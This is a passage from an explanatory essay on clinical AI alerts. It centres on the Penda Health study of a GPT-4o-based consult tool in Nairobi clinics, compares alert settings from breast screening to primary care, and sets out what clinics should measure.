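Alerts can also become more effective over time when an organisation works on them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The program used GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, to check a clinician's notes, tests, diagnosis and treatment during the visit. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but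 could leave their decision unchanged.

Penda gave the program to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, it ran in "shadow mode", which recorded its output without showing it. The study covered almost 40,000 visits between late January and mid-April 2025.

Korom and colleagues tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the program's final check of at least one part of the visit was still red. At first this share was 35% to 40% whether or not clinicians saw the alerts, so the alerts were making little difference. By the end it had dropped to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who didn't.

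| Near the end of the study | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First check was red | 35% of visits | 45–50% of visits |
| Last check was still red | 20% of visits | 40% of visits |

Clinicians who saw the alerts had begun to avoid some of the problems before any alert appeared. If they had resolved red checks only as often as the other group, about 30% of their visits would still have ended in red. So roughly half of the 20-point gap came from better first decisions, and the rest came from changes after an alert.

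This is the reverse of alert fatigue, and Penda's efforts helped bring it about. During the first month, Penda sped up the program and rewrote instructions that caused too many alerts. It then coached clinicians, appointed colleagues to promote the program, and told each clinician how her left-in-red rate compared with others'. An earlier version, which clinicians had to open themselves, had reached only about 60% of visits. The study lasted 11 weeks, so it can't show whether the improvement would continue after the coaching stopped. The clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates had already begun to slip back.

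Timing was part of the problem. Penda first considered checking a visit when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. The final version ran when the clinician finished each part of the record. An early fault caused another check to run when a clinician acknowledged a red alert, which could produce a chain of inappropriate pop-ups.

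Independent doctors who didn't know which group a visit came from found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group where clinicians saw the alerts. During the first month, when clinicians mostly left red alerts unresolved, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and chance could explain both. Visits in the alert group also took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. Patients' reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the groups.

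The left-in-red rate measures compliance rather than good judgement. A clinician might turn a red alert yellow by changing the treatment or by writing a fuller note. One clinician complained that the program marked injections red even after they had documented why the patient couldn't take tablets. Sharing individual rates rewards clinicians for clearing an alert like this whether or not it is right.

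The colours were informative about treatment but not about tests. Reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. For tests, the error rates were 29%, 33% and 31% respectively. A green tick was therefore weak reassurance for either treatment or tests. The reviewers agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

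### What carries over from screening

The next table compares the four settings using figures from the examples and studies already described. These figures illustrate each setting but don't represent every hospital. The ward alert rate is calculated from the TREWS counts and dates, counting one alert per patient visit.

| | Breast screening | Emergency imaging | Ward sepsis alerts | Primary care |
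|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Cancer in about 0.7% | A lung clot in about 10% of scans for one | Sepsis in about 2–7% of visits | Reviewers found treatment errors in about half of Penda visits |
| Alerts per shift | 4–5 per 100 mammograms | About 1 per 10 scans | About 4 per hospital in 8 hours with TREWS, more if alerts repeat | 7–9 first red checks per 20 Penda visits, or almost 80 New York alerts |
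| Cost of checking | A second look, then perhaps a recall and biopsy | Little extra reading, but other patients may wait | A bedside assessment, blood tests and perhaps unneeded antibiotics | A longer visit and a change of plan in front of the patient |
| Time to decide | Days | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours | Before the patient leaves |
| Feedback on outcomes | Weeks after a recall, up to years after a dismissal | Often incomplete | Hours to days, but treatment obscures the answer | Often none, and most Penda patients did not answer follow-up calls |
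| If the clinician ignores a correct alert | Another reader or the next screening may find the cancer | The scan waits its turn, or the clot goes untreated | Treatment may start too late | The wrong treatment may go ahead |

The direction of several screening results probably holds where alerts are frequent. Clinicians respond more when an alert is stronger evidence. The German radiologists seem to have done so with safety-net alerts, and TREWS users confirmed true alerts more often than false ones. Agreement with the AI also overstates reliance on it in both settings. In the Kenyan clinics, some visits that began red ended yellow or green even when nobody saw the alerts, so counting every resolved alert as compliance would have overstated the program's effect.

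The sizes of the effects don't apply where alerts are frequent. A radiologist may see one false flag in 25 mammograms, while a nurse's patient can trigger an alert every 15 minutes. Experienced breast radiologists can often recognise a false flag from the image, but early sepsis may look like many other conditions. The readers who missed more cancers when the AI didn't flag them had no other signal to rely on, whereas ward staff see a patient repeatedly and can notice that he is getting worse.

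Thresholds carry over least of all, even when the program and the disease are the same. The score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. The program would miss more sepsis cases in Michigan if it used Emory's threshold, and would raise more alerts at Emory if it used Michigan's.

The largest gap in the evidence from frequent alerts is how the absence of an alert affects clinicians. The sepsis studies counted the cases the programs missed, but didn't test whether staff recognised those patients later than they would have without a program. The shadow mode in Kenya would let researchers compare the error rates of clinicians who saw a green tick with those of clinicians who didn't, using only visits where the check was green. However, the published error rates for each colour combine both groups.

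The low-prevalence effect is also uncertain outside visual search. A ward nurse doesn't scan hundreds of similar images for a rare target, so she may not be prone to ending a search too soon. But she may still demand more evidence of sepsis on a ward where it is rare.

### What a clinic should measure

A clinic can first run the program for a few weeks with its alerts hidden, as Penda did for half its clinicians. It can then measure how many alerts each shift would receive, and how often clinicians do what the program recommends without seeing its advice. Most studies of compliance lack this second measurement, which serves as a baseline. The clinic can also find faults in the alert threshold before staff learn to ignore the alerts.

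Once the alerts are live, the clinic needs a record of each one: the score, whether anyone saw it, whether it was a repeat, what the clinician had already ordered, what she did next and how long it took. Without the time of the first order, the clinic would count an alert about a patient already on antibiotics as a success. It also can't tell a rejected alert from a display fault unless it knows whether anyone saw the alert. In Kenya, an infant with low oxygen died after several red alerts during the first month, and the investigators couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen them.

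Someone then has to decide which patients had the condition, preferably without knowing which ones had triggered an alert. Sepsis needs particular care because its usual research definition includes tests and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, it may be counted as correct even though the patient didn't have sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2026 study, though they found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived.

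A clinic could estimate a PPV of 15% to within five percentage points by reviewing about 200 alerts. Estimating the rate of missed cases takes a larger sample. If a review of 1,000 patients without an alert found ten with the disease, the true rate among such patients could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Small clinics would have to pool their records to get a sample that large.

The clinic should calculate the response separately for true alerts, false alerts and patients without an alert. It could use Wiczorek and Meyer's method, which is based on the criterion from signal detection theory. They measure compliance by how far the criterion drops below its unaided level after an alert, and reliance on the absence of an alert by how far it rises above that level when there is none. The clinic can estimate the unaided level from the silent period if the patients are similar.

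Breaking down response rates by shift, unit and number of recent alerts would help identify why they are low. If clinicians reject first alerts as often as repeats, silencing repeats may not help much. If they respond well in the morning but not at night, staffing may be a bigger problem than the alert threshold. The clinic could test a remedy by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of its units and changing only one thing at a time, such as replacing a pop-up with an icon.

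Clinicians should see whether their decisions were right, but feedback alone can't make a poor program safe. When Wiczorek and Meyer gave 80 students an inspection task, feedback after each decision made students rely more on an aid that was better than they were and improved their performance, but it didn't stop them from following a worse one. A clinic that finds its alerts are less accurate than its staff should change the program or switch it off rather than expect staff to learn to ignore it.
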